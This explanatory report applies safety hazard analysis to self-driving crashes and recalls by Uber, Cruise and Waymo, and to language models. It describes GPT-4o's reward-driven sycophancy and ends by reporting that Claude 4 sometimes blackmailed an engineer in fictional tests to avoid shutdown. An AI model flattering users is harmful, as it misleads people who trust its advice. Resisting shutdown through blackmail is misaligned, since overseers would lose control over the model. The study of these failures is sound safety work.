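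The researchers concluded that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop, assuming comfortable braking that slows it by about 20 km/h each second. It actually needs 25 metres, because it brakes for three seconds at an average of 30 km/h. A car would cover 50 metres in three seconds at full speed, so the researchers may have forgotten that it slows down. The overestimate adds a safety margin, because the extra 25 metres give the software 1.5 seconds to decide.

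The detector must also place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position, a margin the researchers judged sufficient. It must not miss a person in more than one frame in five. The researchers chose this rate because the camera takes 30 frames a second and the next component ignores changes that last only one frame. That reasoning works if the limit applies to any five consecutive frames. But if a tester averages over a whole second, the detector could pass despite missing someone for six frames in a row, during which the car travels more than three metres.

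Hawkins and colleagues repeat the 50-metre requirement in the AMLAS guidance but give different illustrative numbers for the model's requirements. The detector must locate a person to within 5 pixels and identify whether anyone is present with at least 0.93 accuracy. Five pixels cover more of the road when the person is farther away, and a detector that never reports anyone scores 0.93 if 7% of the test images contain a person.

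### Whom the wording leaves out

When the car is 50 metres away, the detector must identify "pedestrians that are on or close to the crossing". Gauerhof and colleagues define "close" as within one metre and treat everyone farther away as not intending to cross before the car arrives. But a car at 60 km/h takes three seconds to cover 50 metres, long enough for a person to walk about four metres. Someone three metres from the crossing and walking towards it falls outside the requirement but could be in front of the car when it arrives.

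The requirement also leaves out anyone who crosses the road away from the crossing, because the researchers assumed that people cross only there. They assumed daylight too. The woman in Tempe was crossing at night, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk, so a detector could meet every number in the example without having to detect her.

The researchers made these assumptions to keep a teaching example simple, and stated them openly. Writing down the requirements also helped them find gaps in a public set of driving videos, which had no British crossings, no fog, and few pedestrians as far away as 50 metres. On a standard measure that averages over different false-alarm rates, their trial detector missed 29% of pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, and 47% of those between 50 and 75 pixels.

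Still, the two assumptions differ in whether a car can check them. It can measure the light and block self-driving after dark, but it can't check in advance that nobody will step off the pavement between crossings. A limit on where and when a system operates controls a hazard only if the system, or someone supervising it, can detect when the limit no longer holds.

### San Francisco: stopping and then moving again

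The woman in San Francisco was on a crosswalk when the first car hit her. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructs the sequence of events from an investigation that Cruise commissioned, which includes a technical report by the engineering consultancy Exponent. He cautions that parts of the technical report are redacted and advises readers to assume that the investigation presents Cruise as favourably as possible.

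An empty Cruise taxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side when their light turned green. A woman had started crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. During the 2.6 seconds she was in the taxi's lane, the taxi sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted she would be out of its lane before it arrived. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way, and the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph.

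Nearly two seconds before that impact, the taxi's predictions for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The software did not account for collisions between other road users, so it did nothing. About a second after the Nissan hit her, the software lost continuous track of her. She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her. According to the technical report, immediate braking would have avoided contact, but the command to brake came about half a second later. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

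The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, and 0.05 seconds later it began to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. It dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped early because a wheel was spinning against her body, which the software registered only as a fault in the car's movement. Without that fault, the manoeuvre might have continued for up to 100 feet. One side camera had her lower legs in view throughout. She survived with severe injuries.

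### When a fallback manoeuvre becomes the hazard

The taxi pulled over because Cruise had designed it to do so after many types of collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over and staying still according to who was involved, which part of the car was hit, and how severe the collision seemed. The software misclassified this frontal collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. Carrier Management (2024), a trade publication for insurers, reports that Exponent attributed the response to errors about where the woman was, which part of the car hit her, and where the car itself was.

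When something goes wrong, a self-driving car retreats to a state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, which need not be the least risky option. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, since a car left in a traffic lane may cause another crash or block an ambulance. In this crash, the taxi had already stopped, and pulling over made the pedestrian's injuries much worse. In STPA terms, "pull over" is a command that is unsafe in one context, when someone may be under the car.

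Cruise already had a rule for keeping the car still after some collisions, so it had identified the hazard but misunderstood it. The rule's weakness was that it let the car move by default, unless the software recognised a collision that required staying still. The software had to do this just after an impact, when the car's own body hid part of the scene from its laser sensors. Yet two seconds earlier the same software had braked because it treated the unidentified object ahead as a possible pedestrian, and nothing since then had ruled a pedestrian out.

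Koopman recommends that the car instead stay still by default until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who may be under it, and wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over.

Waiting also has a drawback, because a stopped car can block the road. San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads or disrupting emergency scenes. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) suggests that this criticism may have led Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly, though the investigation does not give this reason. But waiting a minute after a collision that may involve a pedestrian seems a small disruption, and a car can still pull over immediately after scraping a parked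 van.

Cruise staff called the sequence "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" in their first analysis. Koopman replies that it is quite foreseeable for a collision to throw a pedestrian into another lane. Koopman has the better case, because an analyst could have found the hazard without imagining the Nissan. The analyst could have applied the guideword "omission" to the step "report where each pedestrian is" and asked what the car would do next if that report was missing after a collision. One answer would have been that the car could drive off with someone underneath.

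### ISO 21448 and unknown scenarios

Car makers have long had a standard, ISO 26262, for hazards from malfunctioning electronics or software. In both crashes the software worked as designed, but the design was inadequate. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards from inadequate design, including those caused by the limits of a trained model. The full standard appeared in 2022, after the Tempe crash and before the one in San Francisco.

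The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether the car behaves safely in them.

| | Car behaves safely | Car behaves unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Developers know the scenario | Area 1: keep it safe and confirm this by testing | Area 2: change the design or restrict its use until the risk is acceptable |
| Developers do not know the scenario | Area 4: no harm, but no evidence either | Area 3: search for such scenarios and show that the remaining risk is acceptably low |

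Developers can't write a test for a scenario in area 3, because nobody has described it. Under the standard, they are expected to make a reasonable search for such scenarios, for example through long road tests, randomised simulations and analysis of the conditions that could trigger a known weakness. They also have to keep watching for them after release. When they find an unsafe scenario, it moves to area 2, where they can fix it. The standard requires an argument that what remains in area 3 is rare or mild enough, but not that area 3 is empty, which nobody could prove.

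Whether a scenario is known depends on whom the developers ask. Jaywalking was in area 2 for Uber's trainers, but the path-prediction software worked as though it did not happen. Cruise's designers may never have considered a person trapped under a car that has just stopped, but an ambulance crew surely would have. Developers could move that scenario into area 2 more cheaply by interviewing the crew than by running any road test. The standard can't help much, though, if developers hear about a scenario and dismiss it as unrealistic.

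### How fast more driving finds rare hazards

Cruise estimated that its software could cause a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. If such events occur independently and once every $M$ miles on average, the chance of seeing at least one in $m$ miles is

$$P = 1 - e^{-m/M}.$$

A 95% chance requires about $3M$ miles, or 30 million miles at the higher rate and 300 million at the lower one. Uber's 50,000 trips around its 11.2-mile loop in Tempe come to about 560,000 miles. The second row of the table is calculated as if all 950 systems in Cruise's recall were driving 100 miles a day.

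| Amount of driving | Miles | Chance of an event if $M$ is 10 million | Chance if $M$ is 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test loop | 0.56 million | 5% | 0.6% |
| 950 cars for a year | 35 million | 97% | 29% |
| The same cars for about 8.7 years | 300 million | Over 99.9% | 95% |

A company with a large fleet could therefore find this hazard within a year if Cruise's higher rate is right, but probably by seriously injuring someone. After a fix, the company would need about 300 million miles without an event to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100 million miles, and miles driven before a major software change may be less relevant.

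Rare hazards are a bigger problem when there are many of them. Suppose a car has 1,000 different unsafe scenarios, each of which occurs once every 100 million miles. Together they cause an event every 100,000 miles. After 10 million miles, the fleet has had about 100 events and its engineers have learned of about 95 scenarios. If they fix all 95 perfectly, 905 remain, and the event rate falls by less than 10%, to about one every 110,000 miles.

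Companies can learn faster if they study smaller failures instead of waiting for a crash. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation of Cruise after the company had stopped operating. Its closing document, *ODI Resume* (2025), records 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians but only 5 collisions. Engineers could have checked each of those conflicts for moments when the software lost track of someone nearby, which happens much more often than a dragging. The search can also be quick once a company knows what to look for. After the crash, Cruise took about three weeks to review its old driving data and simulate comparable collisions.

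Uber's software in Tempe did not assign a person outside a crosswalk the goal of reaching the other side of the road. Uber's operators had already met jaywalkers many times on that road, and each car had a tablet on which they could flag unusual events. Driving more miles would therefore not have solved the problem.

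## Waymo and stopped school buses: a known hazard after a software fix

An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers must stop and wait. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, knew about this hazard and had written software to handle it. Its cars still drove past stopped buses in at least two cities in autumn 2025. Waymo found a cause within weeks and updated every affected car, but the incidents continued.

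One of the early incidents took place in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a driverless car came out of a side street beside a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus and down the other side, close to students getting off. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October because of a media report. It knew of only this incident, but thought earlier ones were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

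The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded many more incidents. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district described a car that passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo about the 19 incidents the district had documented. In that email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo had stopped operating at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted, and whether it had a software fix.

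Waymo had finished installing one a week earlier, on 17 November. It filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

### A rule against blocking buses

Waymo explains the fault in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus "would proceed again" before the bus turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. After that change, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

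The rules against blocking a bus and against passing one that is loading children are both sensible. The danger arose because the software could give the first rule priority over the second, much as Cruise's taxi pulled over with a woman underneath it. The fault appeared only after a different part of the system changed. A team that tested the bus rule in July would have had no reason to doubt the result in September unless it repeated the test with the new predictions.

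Waymo detected the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. The company installed the update between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule. The update stops the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus, and it includes other improvements around school buses. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and reported no collisions.

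### Stopping and staying stopped

Let $t_0$ be the moment a car reaches the bus, $t_1$ the moment the bus's signals end, and $v(t)$ the car's speed. The constraint "stop for the bus" requires

$$v(t) = 0 \quad \text{for some } t \text{ between } t_0 \text{ and } t_1,$$

while "remain stopped until the signals end" requires

$$v(t) = 0 \quad \text{for every } t \text{ between } t_0 \text{ and } t_1.$$

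Suppose the signals stay on for 40 seconds after the car arrives, but the car waits only six seconds before driving past. It has met the weaker constraint but broken the stronger one. It would still pass a test that only checks whether it stops.

The stronger constraint was already law in Texas. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) cites the statute, which drivers violate if they fail to "stop or remain stopped" for a bus showing its signals. Waymo's filing does not include its internal requirement, which may have omitted remaining stopped or given it too low a priority. The description of the fix suggests that the priority was too low.

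In STPA's terms, the car's command to hold its brakes stopped too soon. This is an interpretation, since neither Waymo nor NHTSA uses STPA's categories in these filings. An analyst could also treat "drive on" as the command and class it as unsafe in that context, or as given too early. Whichever label is chosen, the analyst would have to write down when the wait ends, which "stop for the bus" doesn't specify.

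Even waiting "until the signals end" may be too short, because a driver could turn the signals off while a slow child is still crossing. The constraint must also require that nobody is in or about to enter the car's path. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) also covers more than the period when the signals are on. The behaviour under investigation includes passing a bus that is preparing to load, is loading or is just finishing, as well as passing one at any time while its stop arm is out.

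### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that it did so because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo responded that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

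If NHTSA's count is right, the hazard remained after the fix. The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. NHTSA's total is not public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so the counts in this table are invented.

| Period | Weeks of school | Incidents (invented) | Incidents per week |
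|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix was complete, from mid-September 2025 | 9 | 20 | 2.2 |
| After it, if incidents continued until November 2026 | about 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
| After it, if they ended in mid-March 2026 | about 17 | 30 | 1.8 |

In both versions, 60% of the incidents happened after the fix, but the weekly rate falls by two-thirds in one and by only a fifth in the other. If the incidents ended in March, a later change may have solved the problem, in which case the November update contributed little.

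The lack of citations since March is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Schools close for the summer, and a citation requires a camera or a police officer to catch the car. Waymo's first known case did not lead to a citation. Austin alone had documented 19 incidents by late November, while Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault in all cities. At least seven of Austin's incidents therefore either brought no citation or had a different cause.

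A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars drive past. In December 2025, NHTSA asked for the number of encounters. If Waymo's cars had met 10,000 stopped buses since March and waited properly at every one, Waymo could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. That assumes the encounters were independent and varied enough to include side streets, oncoming lanes and buses partly hidden by traffic.

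### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

Austin's count of violations reached 23 in January 2026, and a district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the recall. The NTSB has published a preliminary account of one violation, which looks quite different from the fault Waymo described.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming bus that was picking up students. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it. The car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the company's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle passed, the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

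On this account, the software may have followed the corrected rule. It kept the car still until a person gave the wrong answer to its question about the signals, and then it moved the car. If so, the order of priorities was no longer the problem. The question also suggests that the car's perception was uncertain, although Waymo may have programmed its cars to send the question in all such cases.

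| Possible cause | What the car does | Would the new order of priorities prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The software wants to clear the way for the bus | Stops, then drives on | Yes |
| The sensors miss the lights or the stop arm | Never stops, or drives on when it loses sight of them | No |
| A remote assistant gives a wrong answer | Stops, asks, then drives on | No |

The November update also contained other improvements, so it may have helped with missed signals too. But an engineer who validates a fix by replaying the incidents that led to it mostly learns whether the fix removed the known cause. The hazard, passing a bus while children are getting on or off, can have several causes, and the constraint has to hold for all of them.

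One possible requirement is that a remote "No" cannot release a car whose own cameras show an extended stop arm. This would probably have helped on 12 January if the cameras had a clear view of the arm. But a false detection could then strand a car in the road until somebody fetched it.

### Losing sight of a police officer

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

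Waymo filed the hand-signal recall after a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

This looks like another constraint with the wrong end point, although the published description is too short to be sure. An officer's order to stop holds until the officer changes it, even if the car can no longer detect the officer. Software that acts only on what the sensors detect at each moment will drop the order when a truck passes between the car and the officer. The system has to store the last instruction, just as the sepsis model needed the previous dose as an input to avoid a dangerous jump in dose.

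### Keeping the cars off freeways

The recall for closed lanes covers eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None of the eleven involved a collision. On 10 November, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing all traffic on a freeway. California barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways nationwide on 18 November and was still working on a software fix at the end of the month.

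Waymo had already tried to fix a very similar problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones, and seven near San Francisco on 18 May in which they drove between the cones. Waymo gave two possible reasons: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The company restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June. About three months later, cars were entering closed lanes again. Waymo filed this as a new defect, and it may have a new cause, but the hazard to road workers is the same.

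Withdrawing the cars is also a safety constraint, but it limits where the system may operate rather than how it must behave there. Engineers call the permitted conditions, which can include places, times of day and weather, the operational design domain. A major advantage of a freeway ban is that it does not depend on the part of the system that failed. A car can identify a freeway from its map even if its software cannot recognise a closed lane.

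Other limits are harder to apply. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding. These exclusions are only as good as the predictions of where water will collect.

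The Austin district requested a limit of this kind. A ban on driving at pick-up and drop-off times would have prevented the incident on 12 January whether the cause was the software, the cameras or the assistant. The district was still asking for the ban later that month. It would have taken robotaxis off the streets for a few hours each school day, which seems a modest restriction while the causes were unclear.

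Restricting where a robotaxi drives can also move risk elsewhere. A car that avoids freeways spends more of each trip on local streets, which have more pedestrians and school buses. Constraints can conflict too. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if police direct a robotaxi onto a highway it is not allowed to use. Someone has to decide in advance which instruction takes priority, or the company will repeat the mistake it made with the buses.

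### Fewer serious crashes

Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports earlier company figures of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo made these comparisons itself, and they depend on matching its cars with people who drive on similar roads. The reductions would still be large even if the true figures were a good deal smaller.

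The figures are compatible with the school-bus incidents. A crash rate counts harm, and driving past a stopped bus is a hazard that usually causes none. If one pass in 1,000 hit a child (an invented number), fifty passes would have a 95% chance of causing no collision and leaving the crash rate unchanged. Passing a bus is also rare per mile. At two million miles a week, the 12 citations come to about one per 1.2 million miles. As with the asthma patients in the pneumonia model, a good average can hide a fault that affects a small group, in this case children.

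Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Five other vehicles passed the stopped bus in Austin on 12 January, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often people do this before deciding on the recall. The filing does not give that rate, so readers cannot tell from it whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than people at stopping for school buses.

If the crash figures are roughly right, they are a strong argument for letting the cars keep driving, but they don't justify tolerating the bus hazard, which Waymo can correct without making its cars less safe elsewhere. The figures also describe the software that was running when the crashes were counted. A single Waymo release gave the same fault to about 3,000 cars, whereas millions of human drivers do not all pick up the same bad habit in one month.

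## Language models: harms that release tests did not measure

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this behaviour, sycophancy, as a single-minded pursuit of human approval. It can seriously harm someone who asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI already had a rule that covered this hazard, as Waymo did for school buses. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but no release test measured whether the model followed that rule.

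### Several changes to one reward

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the update, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives a more complicated explanation.

OpenAI tunes its chatbot models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring criteria include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened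 its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Let $w$ be the weight on user ratings, so that an answer's total reward is

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{ratings}}.$$

Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The flattering answer scores higher overall only if $w$, the weight on users' ratings, is above one-third. If $w$ starts at zero and two separate changes each add 0.2, an engineer who tests either change alone will see the candid answer score higher, 0.66 to 0.58. With both changes, $w$ is 0.4 and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.62.

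### A user test that repeated the reward

The update went through several checks before release.

| Check | What it examined | What it could reveal about sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Little, and the results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Little, because the user is usually the victim and means no harm |
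| Hands-on testing | Experts' own impressions of the model | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test with a small group of users | Ratings, preferences between two answers, patterns of use | Very little, because people often like flattery |

An A/B test gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Here the test measured almost the same thing as the new reward signal. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings would do well on a test that counted them, so the good result was weak evidence that the update was safe. The pneumonia model had the same problem, since its test patients had received the same intensive care as its training patients.

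Only OpenAI's expert testers noticed anything wrong. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had explicitly asked the testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose to trust the positive numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The Model Spec named sycophancy, so the company as a whole had not missed the hazard. The case was similar to jaywalking at Uber, which the operators' trainers knew about but the software requirements left out. OpenAI researchers were also working on emotional reliance, in which a user comes to depend on the chatbot for support, but that work was not yet part of release testing.

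A basic test for sycophancy is not hard to build. A tester can ask a model factual questions twice each, favouring a different answer each time, and count how often the model changes its answer to match. This test would not detect a model that encourages someone's anger, but it would have given the testers a measure of sycophancy to weigh against the A/B results.

### Withdrawal and new tests

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Although the company responded within days, ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, so many people received advice from the faulty version.

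OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, block a release even if the A/B tests looked good. It had used some of its earlier tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress, and their results could not directly block a launch. It also said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That is better than rewarding the reaction to a single answer, but it may not protect someone who depends on the chatbot and is very satisfied with it.

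By 2026 OpenAI had tests for harms of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, has a section on mental-health tests with adversarial simulated users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, lists the same kind of test and another called MentalHealthBench. Simulated users improve on a fixed list of questions because they can react to what the model has just written. But sycophancy and emotional reliance do not appear in the headings of the Astra card's safety, health and alignment chapters. The mental-health tests may cover both, but a model can also flatter users who are in good mental health, for example about a bad business plan.

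### No fixed task and no single workflow

The infusion pump and the stop-sign detector each do one job, so analysts can list the steps of that job and apply a guideword to each. A chatbot has no such list of steps. Even for an app that only recommends hiking trails, a language model produced more than a thousand candidate hazards, and ChatGPT answers questions on nearly every topic.

People also change how they use a model after its release. OpenAI wrote that people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that the company had seen less often a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. A hazard analysis written in early 2024 might therefore have been reasonable then but incomplete by the time of the update.

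STPA can still help, because it requires only a command and a context. For example, an analyst could apply its four questions to a chatbot reassuring a user.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Given in the wrong context | The chatbot reassures a user who plans to stop a prescribed drug |
| Withheld when needed | It alarms a frightened user whose symptoms are harmless |
| Given at the wrong time | It reassures a user before asking what the symptoms are |
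| Continued too long | It comforts a user every night for months while the user stops seeing friends |

The last row is emotional reliance, so the questions can lead an analyst to the hazard that OpenAI had researched but not included in its release tests. Turning these rows into requirements is much harder than identifying the hazards. A pump can check whether six minutes have passed since the last bolus, but a chatbot usually can't detect whether a user has stopped seeing friends. To follow "Do not reassure users who are wrong", it would also have to identify which users are wrong.

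### Small effects over a long conversation

Harm can also build up over many replies that each seem acceptable. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Suppose a man thinks there is a 5% chance that his colleagues are plotting against him, and each sympathetic reply multiplies the odds in his mind by 1.2. After $n$ replies, the odds are

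$$\text{odds}_n = \frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 1.2^n.$$

One reply raises his estimate from 5% to 5.9%, which a tester would probably consider harmless, but twenty replies raise it to 67%. These numbers are invented, and real people do not change their minds so steadily. Still, a test that scores replies one at a time has the same weakness as the AI Clinician's four scenarios, which assessed each dose without considering the previous one. The constraint has to apply to the whole conversation, and perhaps to several conversations if the chatbot has a memory. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so generally.

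### STPA for three kinds of model

Rismani and colleagues, whose analysis of a learned insulin controller included its development process, also applied STPA to two other systems. One was a linear model from the Netherlands that warns doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies. The other was the type of text-to-image generator that artists use to plan videos. The researchers wanted to know whether STPA works for such different models and how they would have to change it. For the image generators, the lead author interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15, including developers and artists.

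The researchers kept all four steps of STPA but adapted each one. In the first step, they widened the definition of a loss. They listed six losses for the image generators, including loss of creativity, diversity and reputation. They classed none of the six as a traditional safety loss such as death or injury, so an analysis limited to physical harm would have missed them all. They recommend using existing lists of algorithmic harms and consulting affected communities.

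Rismani and colleagues also changed where they drew the system's boundaries. Developers choose the data, design and filters, but they told the researchers that they had little control over what a model learns internally. The researchers therefore drew the boundaries around the work of developing and using the model. "Use of the platform" was too vague for an image generator with countless uses, so they analysed how one product, a storyboard, is created and published. This let them examine actions that somebody controls, such as typing a prompt, filtering out some pictures and deciding to publish. The same approach would suit a chatbot, but the analysts would have to repeat it for medical questions, personal advice and every other use they considered important.

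The diagrams of who controls what allow a component's role to change. The sepsis alarm only advises doctors, who are free to ignore it. If the hospital requires them to act on every alarm, the alarm in effect controls them. A chatbot's role may change in a similar way when a user stops weighing its advice and just follows it, though no rule marks the change.

The third step, identifying unsafe commands, needed the least change. However, whether a command was unsafe often depended on its social setting rather than its exact timing. Some unsafe commands came from people, such as a developer who sets a filter's threshold too low or a team that receives incomplete safety requirements.

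To the fourth step, identifying why an unsafe command might occur, they added a cause that STPA does not usually cover: the model's abilities or uses change faster than its safeguards. Both changed for GPT-4o, which OpenAI retrained while people were using it more for personal advice. Rismani and colleagues also often found missing feedback between teams. Feedback was also missing at OpenAI, where research on emotional reliance had not reached the people testing the release.

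The study shows that the steps work on a generative model, but it does not measure what share of the hazards the steps find. The lead author did the analyses and checked the results against the literature and with experts. Rismani and colleagues accept that the result depends on the analyst's views, and suggest that several people with different backgrounds analyse the same system and compare their lists. They also claim, reasonably, that writing down the losses first lets other people see an omission and challenge it, though it cannot force anyone to be thorough.

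### The categories that developers track

Large AI companies start from a short list of severe risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to help build better AI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the card rates both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. For self-improvement, it rates Astra High and Sol below High.

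These categories mostly describe what a model can do. A capability test measures whether the model could help somebody make a weapon, not how it affects an ordinary user who trusts it, so a sycophantic model could get the same three ratings as a candid one. OpenAI does test behaviour in other parts of its system cards, but a harm outside the tracked categories is measured only if somebody adds a test for it there.

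The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must assess four named risks from their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, which are roughly those large enough to affect society as a whole, and take account of incidents and experience with similar models.

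That duty to search is closer to hazard analysis than a fixed list is. It could cover sycophancy, because one update can expose hundreds of millions of users to the same fault at once. But a company might decide that each case is a private misfortune and that the risk is not systemic. The duty's effect therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly the company searches and which risks it counts as systemic.

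### The case for listing failures before release

Supporters of systematic hazard analysis can cite GPT-4o as evidence. The hazard already had a name, staff had discussed it, and the company's rules discouraged it. Requiring a test for every named hazard would have exposed the missing test before release, without anyone having to identify a new hazard.

There is also good evidence that developers can reduce a failure once they can measure it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026) used AI agents to retrain models to reduce ten known failures, including sycophancy and deception. Each agent took one failure, searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and tried to improve the model's scores on several public tests. For privacy violations, for example, the agents had three such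 tests (Anthropic, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*, 2026).

The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had not trained against, to audits with several turns of conversation, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Such agents make a list of hazards more valuable, because fixing a listed failure may now take little human time. They don't help find failures, since each agent started with one that somebody had already named and built tests for.

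### The case for training judgement

The opposing view is that no list can cover everything people will ask a general-purpose model to do, so developers should teach it good judgement and release it gradually. The best evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas in the tests Claude acted as an agent with tools such as email.

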